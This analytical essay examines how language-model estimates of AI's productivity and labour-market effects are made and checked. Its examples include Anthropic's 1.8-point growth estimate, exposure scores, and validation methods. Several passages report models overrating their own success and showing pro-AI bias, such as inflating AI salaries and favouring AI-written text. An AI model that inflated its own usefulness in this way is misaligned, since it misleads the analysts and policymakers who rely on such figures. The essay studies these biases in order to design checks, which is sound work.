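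Suppose a task takes 90 minutes alone and 18 minutes with Claude. That is an 80% saving, or a fivefold speedup, and the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. The national sum adds up these logarithms, weighted by each task's share of paid work, with tasks missing from the sample counted as zero. To produce growth of 1.8% a year for ten years, the sum must be about 0.18. It would reach that level if AI made 11% of paid work five times faster and left the rest unchanged (0.11 × 1.61).

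The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that AI doesn't improve in that time, so Anthropic says the result isn't a prediction. But its head of economics, Peter McCrory, told TIME that labour productivity growth in such models would typically equal GDP growth, and Anthropic's slides list economic forecasts and tax revenue among the policy matters to which the estimate is relevant. TIME advised readers to take the numbers with "a large pinch of salt", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* reports that people now finish 90-minute tasks about 80% faster, although nobody timed the tasks.

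### How Anthropic checked the time estimates

Anthropic tested different wordings of the prompt on 1,800 conversations. The estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so they were fairly repeatable.

A harder test used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects whose developers had estimated how long each task would take and then recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description.

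| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for how well the estimates ranked the tasks by length, especially since the developers knew the code. On the log scale, however, the developers' estimates account for 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for only 21%. Claude also overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones and tended to overestimate overall.

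This test covers only the time without AI. Nobody recorded how long the Claude.ai users spent on their tasks, so Anthropic couldn't check the time savings. As with exposure scores, a high correlation can also hide estimates that are consistently too high or too low, and those errors matter most for a growth estimate. If Claude overstated every time without AI by half, the 90-minute task would actually take 60 minutes, its logarithm would fall from 1.61 to 1.20, and the 1.8-point estimate would fall to about 1.35 points.

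Errors of that size are plausible. Epoch AI had three models estimate the hours of work behind changes to a software project. The models' estimates correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

### Work that happens after the chat

Anthropic's main caveat is that it can't see what people do after they leave the conversation. They may check facts, rewrite a draft or return to the task in a new chat. Anthropic prompted Claude to allow for some of this work, but the amount could only be a guess. If the user in the example spends another 30 minutes checking and correcting, the task takes 48 minutes instead of 18. The saving falls from 80% to 47%, and the logarithm from 1.61 to 0.63. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes a loss, though those trials tested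 earlier models.

The company also says that people probably bring Claude the tasks it does best, that Claude's work may be worse than a professional's, and that O\*NET's task lists omit tacit knowledge and relationships. It adds that the estimate leaves out faster innovation and firms reorganising around AI, which could make the true effect larger.

Later studies suggest that checking takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of ChatGPT by researchers affiliated with OpenAI, found that scientists follow up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. A transcript includes those follow-ups, but not the time a scientist spends checking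 a result in the laboratory.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions, and in April 2026 it began surveying users. In one set of responses, the average rating corresponded to "substantially more productive", but Anthropic cautions that the respondents were active users willing to take a survey. Another 42% gave no clear indication either way.

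### The January 2026 revision

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation with a million conversations and responded to two criticisms. The first was that Claude sometimes fails. Claude judged whether it had completed each task and counted 67% of conversations as successes. Multiplying each task's gain by its success rate lowered the growth estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2. For the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software, the estimate fell to 1.0.

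This correction may be too small even if Claude's ratings are accurate. In the example, the corrected speedup is 2.9 times (5 to the power 0.67). But if the user has to redo every failed task by hand, the average time is 18 + 0.33 × 90, or about 48 minutes, a speedup of only 1.9 times. Appel and colleagues' correction would be reasonable if workers knew in advance which parts of a task Claude could do and used it only for those.

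The other criticism was that slow tasks hold back fast ones. Suppose a teacher spends half her time preparing lessons and half teaching, and AI makes preparation five times faster. Under the original formula, she keeps dividing her time equally, so she prepares five times as many lessons but teaches no more of them, which counts as 2.2 times the output. If she instead does the same work as before in less time, she needs 60% of her old hours, so her output per hour rises by a factor of only 1.7. Appel and colleagues' formula matches this second case at one of the settings they report (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Growth is then 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 with the correction for failures. At a setting where workers can easily switch to the tasks AI speeds up most, growth is 2.2 to 2.6 points before that correction.

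Appel and colleagues say that they replicated the original 1.8 points, but they explain in an endnote that they excluded tasks with fewer than 200 conversations because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points. The cut-off has some justification, since a privacy rule had excluded similarly rare tasks from the smaller first sample. But the match is not independent confirmation, and the choice of cut-off affects the estimate more than either correction does.

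### When a model rates its own abilities

Yin and her co-authors, quoted by Northwestern University, call this kind of research circular because "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach". It can be circular in four ways, and each needs a different test.

A model may be rating its own abilities. Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Terminator Economy*, a working paper from the Catholic University of Milan, describe an exposure index for which language models "assess their ability" to perform 19,281 O\*NET tasks. Three small models that anyone can download rated each task from 1 to 5. The researchers used the most common rating, or the lowest if all three differed. They argue that this approach makes the index transparent and that anyone can rerun it with newer models to measure progress.

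The researchers' prompt asked how well text models, image systems and robots could do each task, so the models were mostly rating technology other than themselves. The models' explanations didn't always match their ratings. Mistral, one of the three models, gave cleaning taxis the lowest score but explained that robots could physically do it. The finding that about a third of US employment is highly exposed is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers defined "high" as the top third of scores.

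A newer model's higher ratings of AI may reflect better AI or just more favorable training text. To find out which, researchers can have the model predict its success rate on a random sample of tasks and then attempt them. Experts should grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model did the work. A model that predicts 80% success and achieves 60% overestimates its success rate by 20 percentage points.

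Appel and colleagues make a rough comparison between Claude's ratings of its own success and the results of controlled tests. By Claude's ratings, its success on API requests falls to 50% for tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. In software tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success fell to 50% at 2 hours. For consumer chats, extrapolating from Claude's ratings gives about 19 hours. These gaps could arise because Claude overrates its success, but also because customers choose tasks that suit Claude and chat users can correct it as they go.

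### When a model estimates the benefit of its own use

Anthropic's growth estimate is also circular in another way, because Claude estimated how much time Claude had saved. The best test is a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, times them, and compares the measured saving with the model's estimate for the same tasks.

An easier test is to use another company's model as the judge. METR (2026) applied Anthropic's method to 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff using the coding tool Claude Code, but had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The results implied that staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times faster on these tasks with AI. METR considers this range a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain.

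In a check on 34 transcripts, GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than people did. A preference for its own work can't explain this, because it was judging a competitor's product. METR suggests this happened because GPT-5 tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining, and missed cases where someone later undid the work. It also estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, though the staff were specialists. Staff wouldn't have done 3.5 of eight sampled pieces of work without AI, so they wouldn't have spent the time counted as saved on those.

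A fuller version of the test would have two models judge transcripts from both. In this invented example, the figures are estimated time savings:

| Judge | Claude transcripts | GPT transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 70% |
| GPT | 74% | 72% |

Claude gives its own transcripts 6 points more than GPT does, but it might simply be a more generous judge. The other column suggests that it isn't, because Claude gives GPT's transcripts 2 points less. On average, each model favours its own work by half the difference between these two gaps:

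(6 − (−2)) / 2 = 4 points

This calculation can't detect a shared bias in favour of AI, so it doesn't replace a trial.

### When a model helped make the checking data

Researchers often check one model's ratings against data that another model sorted or scored, as with the exposure measures based on Claude and Copilot conversations. A recent example is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, a model scored how capable AI is at each research task. Relative to the time researchers spend on them, the top fifth of tasks attracted two to four times as much Claude use. The researchers also used automated classifiers to sort the sessions into tasks, so an error in how models understand a task could affect both sides of the comparison. (As with the 2023 scores, physical tasks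 account for part of the pattern.)

Shared errors inflate this kind of agreement too. Suppose half of the variation in each of two measures comes from real differences between tasks and half from error. If the errors are unrelated, the measures correlate at 0.50. If half of the error is common to both, the correlation rises to 0.75.

Researchers can test a model's labels by having people label a random sample of the checking data without seeing them, then repeating the comparison. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran a similar check in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*. They used a version of Qwen, one of the models they were testing, to sort job titles into AI and non-AI jobs. An expert who couldn't see Qwen's labels agreed with 95% of a sample of 200, and leaving Qwen out of the test barely changed the results.

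### When earlier scores are in the training text

The 2023 exposure scores and much commentary on them are public, so newer models have probably trained on some of this text. A model asked about accountants may therefore repeat the common view that they are highly exposed instead of assessing their tasks.

Researchers can test whether a job's reputation affects a model's scores by changing the job title and keeping the task the same. If "reconcile the monthly accounts" scores 0.9 for an accountant and 0.5 for a museum registrar, the model is probably responding to the reputation of accountancy. Researchers can also compare the model's ratings with experts' ratings, both on O\*NET tasks and on newly written tasks of similar difficulty that can't have appeared in the training text. If the model matches the experts much better on the O\*NET tasks, it was probably recalling published scores.

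### How much models favour AI

Trabelsi and colleagues ran this kind of title test on salaries, asking 11 models to estimate pay for real US jobs and comparing the answers with official records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title to make it AI-related, the estimates rose by 10.2%, although the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more than their matches.

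The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by 28% more than for similar computing programmes (95% interval: 13% to 46%). The gap was about 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year. These percentages can represent small numbers of awards, because about a third of the annual records showed none. Still, every model erred in the same direction on both salaries and credentials.

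When the researchers asked models for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or business ideas, AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. This is weaker evidence of bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear, and questions about what is most promising "right now" invite fashionable answers.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training text that associates AI with growth, from instructions that tell models they are AI assistants, and from training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers. They didn't test these explanations. They also cite research in which models preferred text written by other models to text written by people. A judge with that preference might overrate an AI's draft and so overestimate how long a professional would need to match it.

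We can't calculate from these results how much to correct exposure scores or estimates of time savings. A model that overestimates the pay of machine-learning engineers by 10% doesn't necessarily overestimate the time AI saves a lawyer by 10%, and it may even underestimate it. Gemini models overestimate AI salaries, as the other models do, but a Gemini model gave the lowest exposure scores in Yin and colleagues' comparison.

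### Are people any better?

People also misjudge AI's effects. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task, with about 16 tasks per person, according to AI Engineer's account of a talk by METR's Joel Becker. The developers had believed that AI was speeding them up, but METR found that they took 19% longer with it, according to a statement quoted by 4o4-ai. Becker concluded, AI Engineer reports, that asking people how much faster they work can't replace measuring it. The tools have improved greatly, so the 19% is out of date, but the result is a good reason not to treat human estimates as the truth. It also weakens METR's check on GPT-5, which relied on people's estimates.

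A current model may also know more about AI's abilities than an expert did in 2023, who couldn't have known about systems that browse the web and work for hours on their own. But developers assemble most of a model's training text before they finish the model, so what it has learned about AI mostly concerns earlier models, and it could underestimate its own abilities. A model that knows what AI can do may still not know how long a task takes a person, though Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated this better than Claude Sonnet 4.

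Circularity does harm only if it changes the answer, and in some uses the error largely cancels out. If Claude overstates by half how long every task would take without AI, it adds the same 0.41 to the natural logarithm of each estimate. The ranking of tasks stays the same, and so does any measured change from one year to the next, provided the same model does the judging. Anthropic intends to track its estimates over time, but between two editions of its index it switched the model that sorts conversations from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Unless researchers have both versions judge some of the same conversations, they can't tell a change in AI's effects from a change in the judge. The error doesn't cancel in a forecast of tax revenue, which depends on the absolute size of AI's effects.

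### The interests of the model's owner

Anthropic sells Claude and benefits if people believe that Claude saves time. This is a separate problem from having Claude as the judge, and a study can have either problem without the other:

| Estimate | Does a model judge itself or its own product? | Does the publisher sell the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's growth estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's surveys of users | No | Yes |
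| Colombo and colleagues' exposure index | Partly | No |
| METR's study of its own staff | No | No |

If Anthropic used GPT-5 instead of Claude for its estimate, the model would no longer be judging itself, but Anthropic would still choose the sample, the assumptions and what to publish. A university that ran Anthropic's prompts would have no product to sell, but it would get the same errors from Claude. The salary results don't suggest that companies train their models to promote their own products, since models from many developers favoured AI jobs in general.

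Anthropic's record on its growth estimate is fairly good, and it doesn't seem to have been interested only in a large number. It published its prompts and a long list of limitations, and within two months it reported corrections that cut the figure by a third or more. It also kept a cut-off that gave 1.8 points when it could have reported about 5.

Anthropic's interests have a clearer effect on what outsiders can check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. That may be a legitimate reason, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

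Other publishers can exaggerate a company's figures. The study of scientists includes scenarios in which research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI, or grows 15 to 16 times if AI fully automates every step that isn't physical. The study says these results depend on its assumptions and aren't forecasts, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) put "up to 16 times" in its headline. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, readers enter their own expectations about AI, which makes it harder to mistake an assumption for a finding.

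Outside researchers could test the productivity estimates properly if they had the underlying data. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI developers' published analyses often answer the developers' own questions. The paper describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude use and analysed the results. But Anthropic collected the data, and the groups received only aggregates, so they couldn't have timed a user or reread a conversation to check whether Claude had judged it correctly.

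## What an analyst should require before using such a number

Policy analysts usually see a model's estimate after publication, when it is too late to improve the method. They can only ask for information and decide whether the number is good enough for their purpose. Some existing rules for pollsters and government analysts help, but they have gaps, and most don't bind the organisations behind the best-known estimates.

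### Rules that already exist

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, has the most specific rules. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which AAPOR's members amended in June, reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people. Members who publish simulated answers must identify them as AI-generated and describe how they produced them. They must also name the sponsor, give the number of human responses, disclose any instructions to chatbots and explain how researchers checked the AI's output. If a client publicly misrepresents the results, the member must correct the record in a similar forum.

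A member could therefore no longer call a simulation a "Maternal Health Poll", as Heartland Forward did three months before the change. AAPOR expects everyone in the field to follow the code, but can hold only its own members to it. The code also sets no standard of accuracy for simulations beyond a general duty to use suitable methods. A member who has no information about validation can comply by saying so. AAPOR has replaced its fixed five-year review of the code with more frequent reviews because AI's role in surveys is changing so fast (AAPOR, 2026).

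Two large US pollsters limit their own use of simulated respondents. Gallup is testing simulated respondents that it built with the AI company Simile from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will never present simulated answers as human, won't use them in its published population estimates and will publish its validation results. Pew Research Center uses simulation only for experiments. In the center's *Q&A*, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, argues that polls exist to give people a voice, so pollsters should ask real people even if simulations become more accurate. Better evidence could change Gallup's position but wouldn't answer Kennedy's objection. That objection matters most when someone presents a number as what the public wants, and much less when a campaign is choosing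 between two leaflets.

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets broader rules for British government analysts. In it, "shall" marks a requirement, and "should" means that analysts must comply or explain why they haven't. All analysis shall go through quality assurance, and someone other than the analyst shall be responsible for it, even when the work is quick and simple. A department that commissions analysis from outside remains accountable for its quality. The guidance treats AI models as black boxes, systems whose workings nobody can easily see. It recommends testing them regularly and suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. It doesn't require analysts to publish a prompt or try a second model, and it doesn't bind a think tank that publishes a report on its own initiative.

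The US Office of Management and Budget's 2002 information-quality guidelines require federal agencies to document influential figures well enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce them, and allow members of the public to request corrections. The guidelines predate language models, so they don't settle what an agency should do when a company withdraws the model behind a figure. They also don't cover Congress, so the Senate staff could publish their figure of 97 million without meeting them. According to the Department of Energy (2026), a newer memo, M-26-04, directs agencies to enforce "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they buy language models, but a model that meets both principles can still give a poor estimate of job losses.

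If a private organisation publishes an exposure score or a forecast of AI's effects, none of these rules applies to it.

### What researchers propose

In their May 2026 paper, Mouchel and colleagues propose three standards for exposure scores that inform policy. External grounding means the model judges each task from evidence, such as news reports about AI at work, instead of relying on its training alone. Inspectability means outsiders can examine the evidence and reasoning behind each label. Periodic revalidation means researchers repeat the measurement as AI changes and treat old scores as dated.

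Inspectability and revalidation are easy to defend, but the case for grounding is weaker than it looked in May. In November, Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate the tasks with and without news, research and details of the job. The models ranked tasks at least as well without this material, and adding it mainly lowered the scores, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. An analyst should still ask for the evidence, because it gives a reviewer something to check.

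The November paper also shows that the headline count of exposed workers depends on how much credit unbuilt software gets. The version of the index fitted to Claude use gives a lower count than the 2023 scores with half credit and a higher one with no credit.

Another choice is whether to fit the scores to Claude use. Compared with the 2023 scores, the fitted version lowers the share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth, and raises it from 34.2% to 38.4% among the highest-paid fifth. A training scheme for "exposed" workers using the fitted scores would therefore spend more of its money on well-paid people, partly because Claude's users tend to do well-paid work. Mouchel and colleagues also publish an unfitted version and recommend it for describing what AI can do.

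Yin and colleagues say any study that uses these scores should report results from several models. According to a summary of Yin's column for IZA World of Labor, policymakers should also see ranges instead of single figures and shouldn't base labour-market programmes on one model's estimates.

Analysts who periodically revalidate the scores also have to allow for the bias introduced by changing the rater, as Yin and colleagues warn in a passage quoted by Northwestern University. Suppose a 2023 model gave an average score of 0.33 and a 2026 model, using an updated description of AI, gives 0.45. To separate the two effects, researchers can also run the 2026 model with the 2023 description. If that gives 0.41, then 0.08 of the increase comes from changing the rater and 0.04 from updating the description. This works only if the new model's training data about later AI doesn't influence its scores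 under the old description, and it may.

Researchers can repeat such comparisons for longer if they use open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Mouchel and colleagues prefer these models for this reason and because outsiders can inspect them. But they concede that the seven they used are fairly small, and that their results may understate what larger systems can do. A sensible compromise would be a panel of the strongest commercial models and at least one open-weight model.

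### How Skills England fixed an unstable score

Skills England revised its procedure because language models gave unstable scores for how important particular skills are to each occupation in its new classification. In *Appendix B* (2026), the agency reports that even the latest models, such as GPT-5.4, were inconsistent.

Part of the problem was that the question was ambiguous. Occupational categories are broad, and application developers use different programming languages. Suppose 40% of developer jobs require Python, and its importance in those jobs is 90 out of 100. A model asked how important Python is to developers could reasonably answer 90, for the jobs that use it, or 36 (0.4 × 90), for all developers. Averaging repeated runs would make the score more stable, but an average of 63 wouldn't answer either question.

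Skills England split the question in two, asking the model first for the probability that a job in the occupation requires the skill, and then for the skill's importance in jobs that require it. The scores became significantly more consistent and matched a sample of independent ratings more closely.

The agency named its models and published example prompts, which is more than most organisations do. But it didn't report how far the original scores had varied, how many independent ratings it used or how closely the new scores matched them. According to its *UK Standard Skills Classification Development Report*, it had also planned to check the classification against a large collection of CVs, but found this too complex and expensive. The report advises others to rerun prompts on the same data, test them on random samples and keep instructions short, because models seem more likely to skip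 instructions when the list is long. It also recommends both human and AI checks at every stage.

### Correcting an average with real measurements

Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a validation sample, a small set of cases that researchers measure by the best method available, to correct scores that are consistently too high or too low. Researchers can use these cases to estimate the model's average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) developed a form of this correction called prediction-powered inference. In Ludwig and colleagues' applications to finance and politics, changing the model or the wording of the prompt could change the size, sign and significance of an estimate, and a researcher can't tell which version to believe without a validation sample.

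Suppose several models estimate the share of working time that AI saves on each of 10,000 office tasks, and their estimates average 0.40. Researchers choose 400 of the tasks at random and time people doing them with and without AI. The measured saving averages 0.30, while the models' estimates for the same 400 tasks average 0.42.

corrected mean = 0.40 + (0.30 − 0.42) = 0.28

The models' estimates were 0.12 too high on average for the timed tasks, so the analyst subtracts 0.12 from their average for the whole list, 0.40, and gets 0.28. This is slightly below the 0.30 measured on the timed tasks because the models' estimates for that random sample happened to average 0.42.

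The models rated every task on the list, so their average of 0.40 has no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from estimating their error on only 400 tasks. If that error varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.20, then:

standard error = 0.20 / √400 = 0.01

95% interval = 0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.01, or about 0.26 to 0.30

The models' original average is far outside this interval. If the 10,000 tasks were a random sample from a longer list, the analyst would also have to allow for variation in the models' ratings. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error would become √(0.01² + 0.30² / 10,000), or 0.0104, which hardly changes the result.

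If the measured savings also have a standard deviation of 0.30, the timed tasks alone would give an estimate of 0.30 with a wider margin, about 0.03. To match the precision of the corrected mean without the models, researchers would have to time 900 tasks (400 × 0.30² / 0.20²). These figures imply a correlation of 0.78 between the models' ratings and the measured savings, and the models help this much only because the correlation is that high. If it were below 0.5, this simple correction would give a less precise estimate than the timed tasks alone. Refined versions of the correction avoid this by giving poor ratings less weight.

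The same method works for surveys. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can amplify a small sample of real people but not fully replace it. The gain may be modest. *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a presentation by Gligorić, uses an example based on a US dietary survey. Combining 100 human answers with 10,000 from a model gives a gain of about 15%, equivalent to interviewing 115 people instead of 100. People with identical demographic profiles eat very different amounts, and the models couldn't tell them apart.

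Adding many simulated answers to real interviews, with the best possible weighting, multiplies the effective number of interviews by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between simulated and real answers. In the European test of attitudes to AI, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.40, which implies only 9% to 19% more effective interviews. A labour ministry that wanted the precision of 1,000 interviews would still need to conduct about 840 to 920.

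### Where the correction fails

The correction fixes the average for the whole list, not the score for each occupation. If the 10,000 tasks belong to 500 occupations, a sample of 400 averages less than one task per occupation. A ministry that wanted the same precision for each of ten sectors would have to time about 4,000 tasks.

The analyst should also require a random sample that wasn't used in writing the prompt, unlike the Tony Blair Institute's 200 tasks. If experts guess the time saved instead of timing people, the corrected figure estimates the experts' average guess, and the interval doesn't account for the experts' errors.

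For some quantities, no validation sample can exist when the analyst needs it. Nobody can yet measure employment in 2035 or time a worker using software that doesn't exist.

In these cases, the analyst should publish several scenarios and the assumptions behind each, without a confidence interval. An interval based on repeated runs or different models would look just like the one in the example, but readers would have no reason to expect it to contain the true value.

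### Eight things to ask for

These rules and proposals reduce to a short list. Before using a model's estimate, an analyst should ask for:

1. The exact model version and the date of each run.
2. The full prompt, with the rubric and any other material the model received.
3. The model's raw answers for every task, question or simulated person.
4. Results from at least three models from different companies, and from repeated runs and rewordings, with the full range beside the average.
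5. A comparison with human answers or measurements on a separate random sample, including the size of the error.
6. Every step from the raw answers to the headline number, including the analyst's own assumptions.
7. The names of the funders and of anyone who would gain from a high or low figure.
8. A label that stays with the number when someone quotes it.

Raw answers are useful even when nobody has the money to repeat the work. For example, readers can spot the Senate staff's apparent double counting of care aides only because both rows are among the 20 the staff published.

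The label identifying a number as a model's output should be part of the claim, as in "88% of simulated respondents" or "a GPT-4.1 scenario in which 97 million jobs disappear". This makes the label harder to drop, as Sanders did with the Senate staff's label when he quoted their total. People can still remove it, but they have to rewrite the sentence. AAPOR's ban on calling simulations polls works in the same way.

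Here is how four of the best-known estimates compare with the list:

| Requirement | Tony Blair Institute, a fifth of working time | Senate staff, 97 million jobs | Aaru for Heartland Forward, 88% see a serious problem | Anthropic, 1.8 points of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Model named | Model named | Neither | Model named |
| Prompt | Described, not published | Not published | Not published | Published |
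| Raw answers | Not published | Results for 20 of 774 occupations | Not published | Conversations not released |
| Spread across models | None | None | None | Several wordings, but only Claude models |
| Human or measured check | About 200 tasks, also used to refine the prompt | None | None for these questions | 1,000 software tasks, for time without AI only |
| Steps to the headline | Mostly explained | Score-to-jobs step missing | General description only | Published |
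| Who could gain | Largest donor's company | Senator campaigning for related policies | Client campaigning on the issue | Publisher, which sells Claude |
| Label | Missing from some news coverage | In the tables, not the title | "Poll" | Claude's role as judge not in the title |

Anthropic's estimate did best, but it is still unsuitable for forecasting tax revenue because nobody timed the users. Counting how many requirements an estimate meets would be misleading, because a missing check on its level can matter more than all the other requirements combined.

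Some of the estimates would also be easier to fix than others. Heartland Forward could have a pollster put the same questions to 1,000 people. The Tony Blair Institute could release its 19,281 answers and pay for timed tests on a random sample of the tasks. The Senate staff could publish their prompt and remaining rows, but they couldn't get a validation sample for 2035 until that year.

### How strict to be

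The AQuA Book's principle of proportionality is a good guide to how much assurance to require. A number needs more assurance if the method is new, a mistake would harm the public or a decision depends heavily on it, and less if it is one part of a broad body of evidence.

An analyst who only wants ideas from a model needs few checks. A researcher who asks a model which jobs to study, and then interviews people in those jobs, only has to keep the prompt and answers, because the interviews will expose a bad suggestion. If the researcher uses the model's ranking to leave occupations out of the study, the standard should be higher, because no interview will reveal a mistake about those occupations. The researcher should then use several models and have a person review the occupations on which they disagree.

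A headline figure should meet all eight requirements, or the analyst should say which ones it doesn't meet. If the figure will determine who gets money, the analyst should also have a validation sample for the groups affected, an independent reviewer and an expiry date for the figure.

Most of these requirements take little time or money. Saving the version, prompt and answers takes minutes, and running two more models is usually cheap compared with an analyst's time. The validation sample is the main expense. If timing one task takes four workers two hours each at £30 an hour, each task costs £240 and 400 tasks cost £96,000. That is unreasonable for a blog post but only 0.2% of a £50 million training budget. A sample of 100 tasks would cost £24,000 and double the margin in the example to about 0.04, which is still easily precise enough to reject the models' average of 0.40. For opinion research,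 Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000.

Time can be a bigger obstacle to checking an estimate than money. The Government Analysis Function accepts that urgent work may not get full assurance, but tells analysts to say so in a written statement of known limitations. A think tank could include such a statement in two sentences beside its headline figure.

Full publication also has drawbacks. Raw answers can reveal private conversations, so a company may have to publish only the results for each task and let an independent reviewer see the rest. Researchers should also hold back some validation tasks, because developers could train future models on the published ones and make them unreliable for the next test.

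An analyst could also satisfy the list dishonestly by trying ten models and publishing the three that agree. Publicly recording the choice of models and prompts in advance makes this harder. Mouchel and colleagues similarly suggest a pre-registered test for their own index, in which people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of disputed tasks.

If a legislature has to act before anyone can check the number, it can make the spending depend on later data instead of the model's estimate. For example, it could create a retraining fund that releases money for workers in an occupation when official statistics show that employment there has fallen by 5% in a year. The fund might respond late, and it would also pay to retrain workers who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, though they may need retraining just as much. Officials would use the model's ranking only to decide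 which occupations to watch most closely.
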